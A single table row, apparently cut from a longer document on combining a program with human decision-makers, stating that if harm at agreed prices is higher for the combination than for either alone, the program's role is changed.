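| Harm at the agreed prices | Higher than for the program alone or for people alone | Change the program's role |
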